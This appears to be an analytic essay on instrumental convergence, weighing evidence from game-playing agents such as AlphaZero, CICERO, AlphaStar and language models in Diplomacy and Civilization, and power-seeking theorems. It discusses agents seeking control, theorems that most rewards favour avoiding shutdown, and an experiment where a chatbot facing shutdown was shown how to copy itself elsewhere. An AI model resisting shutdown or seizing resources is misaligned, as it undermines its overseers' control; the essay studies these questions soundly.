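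Only one of the nine variants changes the win condition. In ordinary chess, a player who is not in check but has no legal move is stalemated, and the game is a draw. In the variant called Stalemate=win, whoever forces the stalemate wins. The other variants keep the goal but change which moves the rules allow. In Torpedo, for example, a pawn can advance two squares on any move, and in Pawn-sideways it can step left or right in addition to its normal moves.

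| Rules | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Stalemate=win | 1 | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| No castling | 1 | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Self-capture | 1 | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
| Torpedo | 1 | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways | 1 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The new win condition seems to have lowered the value of a rook from 5.63 pawns to 4.76, possibly because a small advantage, such as one extra pawn, wins more endgames when stalemate no longer saves the weaker side. Pawns would then be worth more, so every other piece would be worth fewer pawns. But banning castling, a special move that helps protect the king, lowered the rook's value to 5.02 without changing the goal. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against treating these estimates as a gold standard. The change of goal was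 slight too, since a player who can force stalemate is usually already ahead. Kramnik, who assessed the games, thought the change had little effect on play before the endgame.

AlphaZero won 37.2 percent of the decisive games in this variant by stalemate, but it often stalemated its opponent when it could have given checkmate. Both counted as wins, so its objective did not favor checkmate.

The larger differences appear in variants that make pawns more mobile. In ordinary chess, giving a knight for two pawns loses about one pawn's worth of material. In Pawn-sideways it gains 0.2 pawns, and Tomašev and colleagues report that AlphaZero often made such exchanges. The goal was still checkmate, but pawns had become more useful for achieving it, so their value rose. This supports the view that AlphaZero treats pieces as means. It doesn't show that a trained agent can revise its values when the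 rules change, because a new network was trained from scratch for each variant. The researchers also had no established players of the variants to test these networks against, so they had to assume that the networks were about equally strong.

The Self-capture variant of chess, which lets players take their own pieces, offers a parallel to wasted points in Go. AlphaZero captured its own pieces in 52.5 percent of games, usually to remove a pawn, which can open a line for an attack or give a threatened king a way out. About 1 percent of the self-captures removed its own queen, and most of these were unnecessary and happened in positions it was already winning. AlphaZero got the same reward for a slow win as for a quick one, so once the result was safe, it could lose even its queen without reducing its reward. Like its sacrifices, these captures are evidence against a fixed desire for material.

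In Shatranj, an early form of chess, material was part of the goal. According to Tomašev and colleagues, a player could win by capturing everything except the opposing king. Taking the last piece would win the game, as taking the eighteenth supply center does in Diplomacy, so neither move is good evidence of a player's attitude to material.

### Would a player who wants to lose pieces still seek control?

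Losing chess reverses the usual goal, so a player wins by losing all their pieces. A player who can capture must do so, and the king is an ordinary piece. The examples below are thought experiments based on those rules, not results from trained agents.

Suppose White has only a rook, on a1, and Black has only a pawn, on b3. White moves the rook to a2, where the pawn has to take it, and White wins. If White had a king on h1 instead, the king would need five moves to reach a square that the pawn attacks, and the pawn could become a stronger piece after two. The rook's mobility is therefore useful even though White is trying to lose the rook. Mobility can also be a burden, because Black can place a piece in a rook's path and force the rook to take it.

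In losing chess, material would stop being a resource, but players would still have reason to seek a kind of control. Each would try to force the opponent to capture while keeping their own choices open. If "resources" means material, losing chess is a counterexample to the idea that every goal in chess favors gathering them. If it means control over what the opponent can do, players have reason to seek it in both games, though largely because both set two players against each other. Someone trying to give away 16 pieces with nobody resisting would not need that control.

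Losing chess also can't isolate the effect of the goal, because it changes both the goal and the rules of chess. Its designers had to make captures compulsory because otherwise both players would refuse to take anything and the game would stall.

Researchers could test these predictions by training AlphaZero on losing chess and fitting the same formula for piece values. They would have to look at the raw weights, because dividing by the pawn's weight would hide the reversal. If an extra pawn had a weight of −0.1 and an extra rook −0.2, the rook would come out as worth two pawns, just as it would if both weights were positive. To find out whether the agent still sought control, they could measure how often it left its opponent with only one legal move, and whether it did so more often as it improved.

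## Do language models that play strategy games also expand?

A general language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can play a game from a written description of the rules and a goal, without first practicing against itself as AlphaZero did. Its developers usually haven't trained it on that game's reward, so a direct reward for gold or minerals is unlikely to explain why it expands. But it has learned from human writing, including strategy advice, so it is more likely to be copying people.

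A model trained to follow instructions may also expand simply because the prompt, the text that researchers give it, recommends expansion or lists nearby targets.

### Supply centers without special training

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had general models play Diplomacy, including its negotiations, without training them for the game. A program described the board in text and listed, for each unit, the nearest supply centers that the player did not control. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The games ended in 1925 at the latest, and the score was

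years survived + supply centers at the end + years remaining after a win

OpenAI's o3 scored 41.2 on average, Kimi-K2 40.6, and the much smaller Gemma-3-12B 29.4. These scores can't be converted into center counts, because players with different average center counts can get the same score. If years count from 1900, as the size of the scores suggests, a player that survived every game with an average of 16.2 centers would average 41.2 points. A player that won half its games in 1920 with 18 centers and survived the rest with an average of 9.4 would get the same score with an overall average of 13.7 centers.

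The effect of the prompt is clearer. With the basic instructions, Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, ordered its units to hold their positions 58.9 percent of the time. Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly aggressive versions, which lowered the share to 45.8, 40.8 and 24.1 percent. The last version included the line "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE" and required the model to state how many centers it would capture, and did not allow zero. Playing as France under this version, Devstral-Small captured nearly twice as many centers and raised its win rate from 3 in 10 to 9 in 10.

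Attacking more won more games, so the models' earlier passivity was probably a mistake rather than restraint. But the last prompt also added examples of how to support an attack, and a larger share of the models' moves succeeded. Some of the extra centers may have come from better technique rather than greater aggression.

In the experiment that came closest to using a cooperative prompt, the researchers told the model playing Turkey to win over six hostile powers, for example by apologizing or appealing to fairness. They measured whether the other powers became less hostile, but not how many centers Turkey gained or gave up.

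### Restraint or passivity?

One model, o3, may have shown restraint. It kept good relations with other players even when it had a large army, and Duffy and colleagues suspected that these relations made it reluctant to take territory from allies. They therefore repeated the games without messages, and o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points, a gap that could easily be chance, to 3.1, which is unlikely to be chance.

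This fits their explanation, but removing messages also changed how Kimi-K2 and the six opponents played. Kimi-K2 may have depended on negotiation more than o3 did, in which case o3's lead would have grown even if o3 had never spared an ally. A more direct test would be to count how often o3 could have taken an ally's center but did not.

Promise-keeping is also ambiguous evidence of restraint. In eight games per model, Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 18.9 percent of its defensive promises, such as non-aggression pacts, and Kimi-K2 broke 49.3 percent. But a unit that holds its position every turn keeps a non-aggression pact automatically, and the program made a unit hold when a model repeatedly failed to give it a valid order. A model could therefore keep a pact through incompetence. It could also break a promise to join an attack by giving an invalid order.

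In *DipLLM*, by contrast, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model specifically to play Diplomacy without messages. They generated games with DipNet, which had learned from people, and estimated the value of its orders using piKL, the planning method behind CICERO. They then trained the language model to favor orders that scored well and stayed close to human play. They report that it outperformed CICERO with 1.5 percent as much training data. Because both the score and human examples shaped its play, its captures are weak evidence of what a general model would do.

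### Different ways to win Civilization

In the *Civilization* games, players found cities, develop technology and raise armies over hundreds of turns. There are several ways to win, and most of them don't require a player to take anyone's territory. These are the victories in the version of *Civilization V* that Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Vox Deorum*, used:

| Victory | What the player must do | Does territory count directly? |
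|---|---|---|
| Domination | Control every original capital or make its owner a vassal | Yes |
| Science | Be the first to complete and launch a spaceship | No |
| Culture | Attract enough tourism to outpace the other civilizations' culture | No |
| Diplomacy | Gain enough delegates to be elected World Leader | No |
| Time | Have the highest score when the game ends | Partly, because cities add to the score |

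For a player pursuing science, culture or diplomacy, new cities are only a means to that goal. If models expanded when pursuing each of the three, that would come close to showing convergence across goals within one game. The goals in earlier examples, such as rewarding StarCraft II agents for resources or for marines, were more alike.

Chen and colleagues ran 2,327 games on small maps with four players. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, played 983 of them, and GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Z.ai, played 425. The other 919 were a baseline in which the game's own program made all the decisions. The language models set the overall strategy, including which type of victory to pursue and whether to favor expansion, while the game's program moved the units and managed the cities.

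Both models won about as often as the baseline but pursued different types of victory. GPT-OSS-120B spent 44.2 percentage points more of its time pursuing domination than the baseline did, and 24.5 points less pursuing science. GLM-4.6 spent 11.5 points more on domination and 15.6 points more on culture.

GPT-OSS-120B's preference for conquest isn't good evidence that it pursued territory for its own sake, since a domination victory requires controlling or subduing rival capitals. The preference also didn't make it win more often. It may have come from human writing about the game or from the prompt. In the one early turn that Chen and colleagues print in full, the progress report covers domination and culture but lists science and diplomacy as not yet available.

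That turn also shows a model expanding to pursue a victory that doesn't require territory. The model was playing Poland on turn 12 and aiming for a culture victory. It kept a strategy called "EarlyExpansion", which favors building settlers, the units that found cities. Its stated reason was that expansion fitted its culture plan, but the prompt also recommended this strategy whenever good land was available and competition for it was manageable.

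A single turn isn't enough to tell whether models aiming for culture usually expand as much as those aiming for conquest. Chen and colleagues compare victories and strategies, but they don't report the number of cities for each goal. Anyone with the game records could make that comparison, because the models received reports of every visible player's cities and territory. The comparison would have to account for the program that carried out the strategy, which might build similar numbers of cities whatever victory the model chose.

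The same team's later work could help measure how useful the cities were. In *CivBench*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained models on the state of the game at each turn to estimate every player's chance of winning. If founding a city raised that estimate for players pursuing each type of victory, expansion would probably be useful whichever victory a player pursued.

### City counts from 2026

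In April 2026, newer models played *Civilization VI* with direct control over their cities and units. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), a separate project with the same name, reports 23 games against the game's built-in opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 played eight each, Gemini 3.1 Pro six and Kimi-K2.5 one. The table compares each model's average number of cities with the targets in the written advice the models received.

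| Model | Cities on turn 50 | Cities on turn 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.83 | 4.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.83 | 4.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.67 | 4.00 |
| Kimi-K2.5, one game | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Target in the advice | 2 on turn 40, 3 on turn 60 | 4 to 5 |

The three models that played several games stayed close to the targets on average. The models were also advised that each city multiplies a player's output, and that a settler is usually the best thing to build when a player has too few cities. The counts therefore show that these models could expand, but not that they would have expanded without being told to. Earlier test games used a more basic setup but differed in too many ways to serve as a comparison.

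The models won three games, all through science. Expansion may have helped, since cities produce research, but three wins are too few to show how much. Four other games allowed only a military victory, and the models won none of them. Comparing city counts between the two kinds of game would show whether a military goal led to more expansion, although the maps also differed. The published averages, 2.83 and 4.67, probably leave out the military games, because they are possible for six games but not for eight. The complete logs are public, so others could count the cities in all 23 games.

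Models also failed to expand when they had planned to. Andrews and colleagues checked whether models carried out 142 commitments from their game diaries within ten turns of writing them, giving half credit for partial completion. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.2 percent, GPT-5.4 63.2 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.8 percent. One model did not carry out the commitment "Found second city" in time. A model in that position may have lost track of the plan, or dropped it for a good reason, such as an approaching army. The score counts both as failures, but neither suggests that the model treated one city as enough.

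*SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence of incompetence. Jin and colleagues tested agents in CivRealm, which uses FreeCiv, an open-source relative of *Civilization*. Existing language-model agents built too many military units, neglected their cities and expanded "in arbitrary directions". The researchers attribute the poor choice of direction to the game's use of coordinates for positions, from which the models struggled to work out which places were close together.

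The researchers described distances and threats in words and had the model plan its cities separately from its army, without retraining it. Their agent developed its cities significantly better than all five language-model agents they compared it with. This suggests that the other agents' less developed cities were not a sign of restraint. But the prompts also contained strategic advice from experts, so the improvement doesn't show what the model would have built without that advice.

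The goal in CivRealm was a high final score. If that score counts cities, as it does in *Civilization V*, expansion was partly a goal in itself. Even so, an agent that pursued only the score should have expanded more sensibly than the existing agents did.

Studies of language models in StarCraft II have similar problems. *RTSGameBench* (2026) explains that in a text version of the game, the model chooses only broad actions while scripts control all the units. A prompt in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) has an item headed "Mineral Surplus & Expansion", so a model that builds a second base may be following instructions. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) came out in August, but its records of computing use describe experiments with GPT-4o mini from January and February 2025, so weak play in those experiments is not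 evidence about current models.

### Would a model expand without being told to win?

The instructions in *Vox Deorum* described the model as an expert player, listed the possible victories and asked it to make high-level decisions, but never explicitly told it to win. The model in the Polish example kept expanding without such an order. But expert players usually try to win, so the model may have inferred that goal from its role. It may also have imitated what experts do in the opening.

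An experimenter could separate these explanations by randomly assigning each model a type of victory to pursue and removing all advice about expansion. Random assignment matters because a model that chooses its own goal may pick conquest only after it has built a large empire. Other models could receive a goal that new cities don't help with, such as keeping the first city safe until turn 100 in a game without opponents. If the models expanded for science, culture and diplomacy but not for this goal, they would be treating cities as a means. If they expanded for every goal, habit or copying would be a better explanation.

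Changing the rules would help to show whether a model is copying familiar strategy advice. Suppose each new city slowed research so much that a player with one city would launch a spaceship first. A model that copied the advice would keep founding cities, while one that worked out the consequences of the new rule would stop at one.

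## Does acquisition count as evidence if control is part of winning?

A skeptic can agree that these agents gathered resources and took territory, and still deny that this supports instrumental convergence:

1. In these games, control of resources or territory is part of winning, or the developers reward it.
2. Acquisition is evidence of instrumental convergence only if the agent is pursuing an unrelated goal.
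3. So these agents provide no evidence of instrumental convergence.

The argument is strong for Diplomacy and weak for chess, and no means could meet its demand for an "unrelated" goal.

### What counts as part of winning?

"Part of winning" can mean that acquisition fulfills the win condition, or only that it is a step toward it. A player wins Diplomacy by holding 18 supply centers, so acquiring them fulfills the win condition. Mining in StarCraft II is only a step toward winning, since a player can mine the whole map and still lose. If every such step counted as part of winning, nothing an agent did to reach a goal could be evidence that it acquires means. The objection that acquisition isn't evidence when control is part of winning therefore needs the first meaning, so it applies to supply centers in Diplomacy but not to mining in StarCraft II.

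| Game and agent | What the agent acquired | Does it fulfill the win condition? | Did the developers reward it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy, CICERO | Supply centers | Yes | Probably, through the score |
| Dota 2, OpenAI Five | Gold | No | Yes |
| StarCraft II, AlphaStar | Minerals and bases | No | Not directly |
| Chess, AlphaZero | Material | No | No |

The skeptic is right that controlling supply centers is part of winning Diplomacy. OpenAI Five's reward also gave it enough reason to farm gold, whether or not gold helped it win. AlphaStar is harder to classify because its developers sometimes rewarded it for following human strategies, which could include building extra bases. The skeptic's claim is false for chess, where having more material is not part of the definition of winning.

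The skeptic may reply that control should be measured by how much an agent restricts its opponent, not by how many pieces it has. Winning at chess partly means taking away the opponent's moves, since checkmate leaves the opponent no legal way to save the king. By that measure, AlphaZero's restrictive play is no better evidence than CICERO's captures. But AlphaZero also came to value its own pieces, although the rules give no credit for them and nobody rewarded it for keeping them or showed it how.

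### Does the goal have to be unrelated?

A means is always related to its goal because it helps achieve that goal. If minerals did not affect AlphaStar's chances of winning, its mining would be a mistake or a habit, not evidence that agents acquire what they need. The skeptic can reasonably require only that the goal be defined without reference to the resource. Checkmate meets this condition, since a player can deliver it with few pieces or many.

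One agent acquiring something its goal doesn't mention isn't enough to show convergence. Langosco and colleagues' agent collected keys, although its reward was only for opening chests. But keys are useful for little besides opening locks, so this behavior doesn't suggest that agents in general seek them.

Showing convergence requires a variety of goals as well as situations. The four games vary the situation, from a chessboard to a map of Europe, but the goal varies much less, because in all of them the agent tries to do better than its opponents.

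A close connection between a resource and one goal can also be less of a problem if agents acquire the resource when pursuing a variety of goals. For example, if agents playing *Civilization* founded more cities whichever victory they pursued, it would matter less that cities also add to the score.

### An ordinary example or a worrying one?

People who look for instrumental convergence in games disagree about what counts as an example. Some accept AlphaStar as an ordinary one, because it gathers minerals even though having them isn't part of winning. They think it doesn't matter that everyone expected this, because a theory should pass obvious tests before anyone tries it on surprising ones.

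Others would count acquisition as evidence only if an agent took over while pursuing a goal that didn't require it. Duplicating a strawberry is a typical example of such a goal. An agent would need a laboratory and extensive knowledge to do it, but it shouldn't need to seize everyone else's laboratories. Conquering the map in a war game doesn't meet this standard, because conquest is the player's goal.

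The two sides are asking different questions. Acquisition is useful if it helps the agent reach its goal, unwanted if it goes beyond what the people who set the goal would accept, and unlimited if the agent would always seek more.

Suppose an agent plays alone and has to build a monument that costs 1,000 coins. It has a 1 percent chance of failing if it collects exactly that much, and each extra 1,000 coins halves the risk. An agent that cares only about its chance of success always has a reason to collect more, even though one monument is a modest goal.

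Suppose that collecting each reserve delays the monument, and that the agent considers each delay as bad as 0.1 percentage points of extra risk. The first three reserves lower the risk by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 points, so they are worth the wait. The fourth would lower it by only 0.0625, so the agent stops at three. Its acquisition is useful and limited, but still unwanted if the person who ordered the monument needed those 3,000 coins for something else.

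An agent may have no reason to acquire extra resources if doing so would delay its goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational for this agent because it would make the person wait longer.

AlphaStar's mining is an example of useful acquisition, but not of unwanted acquisition, because its developers wanted it to defeat its opponent and set no limit on what it could take. Developers could test for unwanted acquisition by training an agent only to complete a monument, telling it that half the map belongs to someone else, and counting how often it mines in that half.

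The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws a similar distinction among three claims:

- Certain things would help with many goals.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- They are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. AlphaZero has no competing concerns, since its reward depends only on the result of the game. Its play can show that pieces help it win and that it learned to favor having them, but not how far an agent with several goals would go to acquire something.

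### Why does it matter that the agents have rivals?

All four games are contests, and having opponents gives players an additional reason to acquire things. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* formalizes part of this reason. It defines a player's power as the best result the player could expect if everyone else kept to their current strategies, averaged over the goals the player might have.

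His theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. In these games, the players' power adds up to at least that total, and equals it only when every player is already responding to the others as well as possible.

Suppose, for example, that two people play rock-paper-scissors and each wants only to win. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so their rewards always add up to 0.

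| First player's strategy | Second player's strategy | First player's power | Second player's power | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Always scissors | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always rock | Random | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random | Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, both players have the power to win, because each could beat the other's predictable choice. If the second player improves by choosing at random, the first player loses that opportunity and can no longer expect to gain anything. The second player's own power stays at 1, because the first still plays rock every time.

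As players improve, then, one player's power tends to come at another's expense. The theorem covers only games in which all players choose once, simultaneously, and it isn't about minerals or territory specifically. But in StarCraft II, a base beside a mineral field both earns income and keeps the opponent from earning it there. A player who doesn't need the income may still want the base to deny it to the opponent, but that reason disappears when nobody else wants the minerals.

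An agent in a contest may therefore acquire resources more because it has rivals than because resources are generally useful. But agents can also learn to acquire resources without rivals. The agent that collected keys trained alone in its mazes, and the StarCraft II agent that built workers in a mini-game had no opponent.

Contests between two sides also rule out cooperation and trade, one of the main alternatives to taking things. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are convergent means too, so intelligent systems would have to become ethical. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares's own model predicts that an agent will trade only while it gains more by trading than by force.

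Chess, StarCraft II and Dota 2 can't test which of them is right, because any deal that improves one side's chances of winning reduces the other's. Diplomacy can, since it has seven players, and CICERO bargained over supply centers. But its developers built it to negotiate, so its bargaining doesn't show that an agent would learn to trade on its own.

### How much should an observation change our minds?

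The dispute over ordinary examples is partly about probability. Evidence favors one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. Dividing the two probabilities gives the likelihood ratio, and

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose an observer wants to know whether an agent values territory only as a means to winning or for its own sake.

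| Observation | Probability if territory is only a means | Probability if the agent values it for its own sake | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent farms early in the match | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| The agent concedes territory when ahead | 80% | 10% | 8 |

Farming has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged. Conceding territory has a ratio of 8. An observer who began with even odds that territory is only a means would move to 8 to 1, or 89 percent. One who began at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, would move to 2 to 1, or 67 percent.

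The ratio depends on which explanations the observer compares. A clumsy agent might concede territory by mistake in half its matches, whatever it valued. Against that explanation, the ratio is only 80 ÷ 50, or 1.6. The Go programs that gave up points when playing to win are better evidence than a single concession, because the same networks kept far more territory when their developers changed the goal.

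An observer also cannot multiply by 8 for every match, because a single network tends to behave the same way each time. A hundred concessions by one agent are therefore much weaker evidence than one concession by each of a hundred separately trained agents.

The convergence hypothesis is that gathering resources helps with most goals. An alternative is that it helps mainly in contests. Both predict that a strong StarCraft II player will mine, so AlphaStar's mining barely favors either one (the likelihood ratio is about 1). Further war games would add almost nothing, but a task without opponents would be more informative. If an agent had an 80 percent chance of gathering resources in that task under the first hypothesis and a 20 percent chance under the second, seeing it gather them would favor the first with a likelihood ratio of 4.

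AlphaZero's valuation of pieces doesn't distinguish between these two hypotheses either, but it is strong evidence against a third, that agents acquire only what their developers reward or what people have shown them. The skeptic is therefore wrong that these games provide no evidence, because they count against some alternatives to convergence, though not all.

If instrumental convergence is true, acquisition is weak evidence of what an agent ultimately wants. Arbital gives the example of finding a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. We could infer that technologically advanced aliens had built it even if we didn't know what it was for, because many different goals could have led them to build something like it. Similarly, a large, well-run economy in a strategy game is evidence of a capable player, but that player could have any of several goals.

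### Does the desire for control come from evolution?

Another objection is that people expect AI systems to seek control only because humans do. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published by Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun (2019) argue that intelligence provides the means to achieve goals but not the goals themselves. Animals have a survival instinct because of natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so the intelligence of AI systems can serve whatever goals people set.

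Zador and LeCun add that even intelligent animals don't always seek dominance. Orangutans live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite a related view from the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), who sees no reason to expect AI systems to work against human values or get around human safeguards.

AlphaZero and OpenAI Five had no evolved instincts, yet both learned to take control from their opponents. Zador and LeCun can accept this, because people gave these agents the goal of defeating an opponent, and the agents acquired what that goal required. Zador and LeCun reject the idea that an AI system would decide to dominate people of its own accord.

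The games are evidence that an agent can take control without having anything like a human drive for dominance. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* distinguishes the lasting drives of evolved creatures from the narrow, context-dependent targets that people give to machines. Winning a match is a narrow target, and it was enough to produce expansion and conquest within the match. This doesn't show that an agent would resist being switched off or act outside the game.

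Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* raises the objection against instrumental convergence by name. It argues that the thesis compares AI too closely with living things, because people can make a well-designed system's goals conditional and keep control of them. The game agents neither confirm nor refute this. Their developers controlled the goal but chose one that rewarded taking control from an opponent.

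The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave the opposite answer in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) when the writer asked him whether the chatbot Claude has a survival instinct. He thinks any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will use them. The article describes an experiment in which researchers instructed a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, told it that it was about to be shut down, and explained how it might copy itself to another server. Like the agents in the games, the chatbot had a single overriding goal, so its behavior is weak evidence about systems with several goals.

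### Is competitive training a kind of evolution?

Defenders of the evolution objection could reply that these agents did go through something like natural selection. In self-play, each new version of an agent inherits most of its parameters from the previous one, and training weakens the habits that lose games. If this counts as evolution, the agents aren't examples of acquisitiveness arising without evolution.

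*The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, discusses a general form of this idea, which it attributes to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. He argues that AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection: they vary, some variants do better than others, and their successors inherit the differences. He therefore expects selection to make advanced systems selfish and eager to dominate.

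Boudry and Friederich answer that evolution can meet these conditions and still differ greatly from evolution in the wild. The more closely intelligent designers direct it, the more it resembles domestication, in which breeders can favor docile animals. They do agree with Hendrycks that selection could make superintelligent systems dangerous if those systems reproduced and competed without human supervision.

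Self-play falls somewhere in between. The developers of AlphaStar and AlphaZero chose what counted as success, as a breeder does, and an algorithm calculated changes to the network rather than relying on random mutations. But they chose victory over rivals, which favors taking control much more than a breeder's preference for docility would.

If competitive training counts as evolution, then some AI systems have been through evolution, which makes the evolution objection less reassuring. Selection and usefulness can also both explain the behavior, since training could favor gathering resources because it helped the agent win.

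### What do the power theorems prove?

Mathematical results might extend what we see in games to untested goals. The best known are in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021). *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) explains what these results prove and assume.

Turner and colleagues consider an agent that moves among finitely many states and is rewarded according to the state it is in. They define a state's power as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have. They prove that keeping options open is the best choice under "most" rewards, in a special sense that depends on swapping rewards between states.

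Suppose an agent can go left, to state A, or right, where it can choose between B and C. It stays in whichever of the three states it reaches. The rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and we ignore any delay or reward along the way. There are six ways to assign them:

| Reward in A | Reward in B | Reward in C | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
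| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

Going right is better in four of the six cases. An agent that goes right can get an average reward of 2.67, compared with 2 for one that goes left, so the right side has more power. The general theorem also applies when the two sides are more complicated, as long as the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that the smaller set would fit inside the larger if we relabeled some of the states.

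Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown. If shutting down leads to a single state that the agent can never leave, most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown. They conjecture that the best policies also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. The theorems Thorstad presents do not prove this conjecture.

AlphaStar needs minerals to build an army and an army to win, which explains its mining without the theorem. Its mining doesn't test the theorem either, because the theorem compares many possible rewards in the same environment. A closer test would assign random rewards to the final positions of a small game, train a separate agent on each assignment, and count how many agents gathered resources along the way. Even then, the agents could depart from the theorem's predictions because they lack skill, since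 the theorem describes the best possible behavior.

### Do the theorems extend the result beyond games?

Thorstad objects that counting rewards leaves out how people choose them. Developers don't pick a reward by rearranging a sensible one, even though most such rearrangements might favor something terrible. The developers of all four strategy-game agents chose to reward winning, or a score closely tied to it, so we can't treat the agents' goals as a random sample of possible goals.

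The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent could, for example, count sheep forever. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rewards favor going there. In the example above, replacing A with ten harmless states would give the left side the highest reward in 10 out of 12 cases, instead of one in three.

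Defenders of the theorem could answer that a sensible agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but he notes that accepting it means giving up the method of counting. We would then have to ask what the agent values. The same problem would affect a count of goals in StarCraft II, where a large map has a huge number of final positions that differ only in where a few idle workers stand.

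Keeping options open also differs from gathering resources. Gallow draws this distinction by imagining an agent whose desires are chosen at random. Each day the agent sees one of five prizes and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If each prize is equally likely to be its favorite, it takes the first only one time in five, so it tends to choose whatever leaves it more choices later.

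But this tendency can favor danger over safety. Gallow imagines a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that, if the agent survives, leads to the same choice again. An agent with random desires would tend to favor roulette, because it makes more later choices possible. In a milder case, a StarCraft II player who could win immediately would have more choices if they prolonged the match, but should end it if they want to win.

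Gallow also distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what would be rational to pursue. He writes that being a billionaire might help him, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. An agent rewarded only for winning has no such preference about how it spends a match, so strategy games leave out some of the reasons that might stop another agent from acquiring more.

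*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the thesis against both critics. Tarsney replaces Turner and colleagues' model with a more general one, in which an agent makes a series of choices and its goals can rank the final outcomes in any way. He concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. In reply to the point about developers, he argues that a default tendency still matters if they can't be very confident, before releasing a system, that training has removed it. But he is unsure how hard it will be to remove.

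Thorstad doubts that the mistakes of simple game agents will carry over to more capable systems. He accepts that an agent can learn to collect keys instead of opening chests, but thinks a model trained on vast amounts of text is much less likely to do so. When he suggested this strategy to the language model GPT-4o, it replied that hoarding keys would be counterproductive.

However, explaining a mistake is easier than avoiding it. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested in mazes usually, but not always, left the key alone when there was no door to open.

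Tarsney proves that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals, which limits what we can predict from power alone. In the ten-minute game, for example, buying a worker makes some later positions possible and buying a soldier makes others possible, so neither purchase gives more power for every goal.

The prediction is more useful for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since having almost every option helps with almost any goal. Strategy games provide little evidence about such agents. In StarCraft II, an agent that controls nearly the whole map usually wins before anyone can see what it would do with that control.
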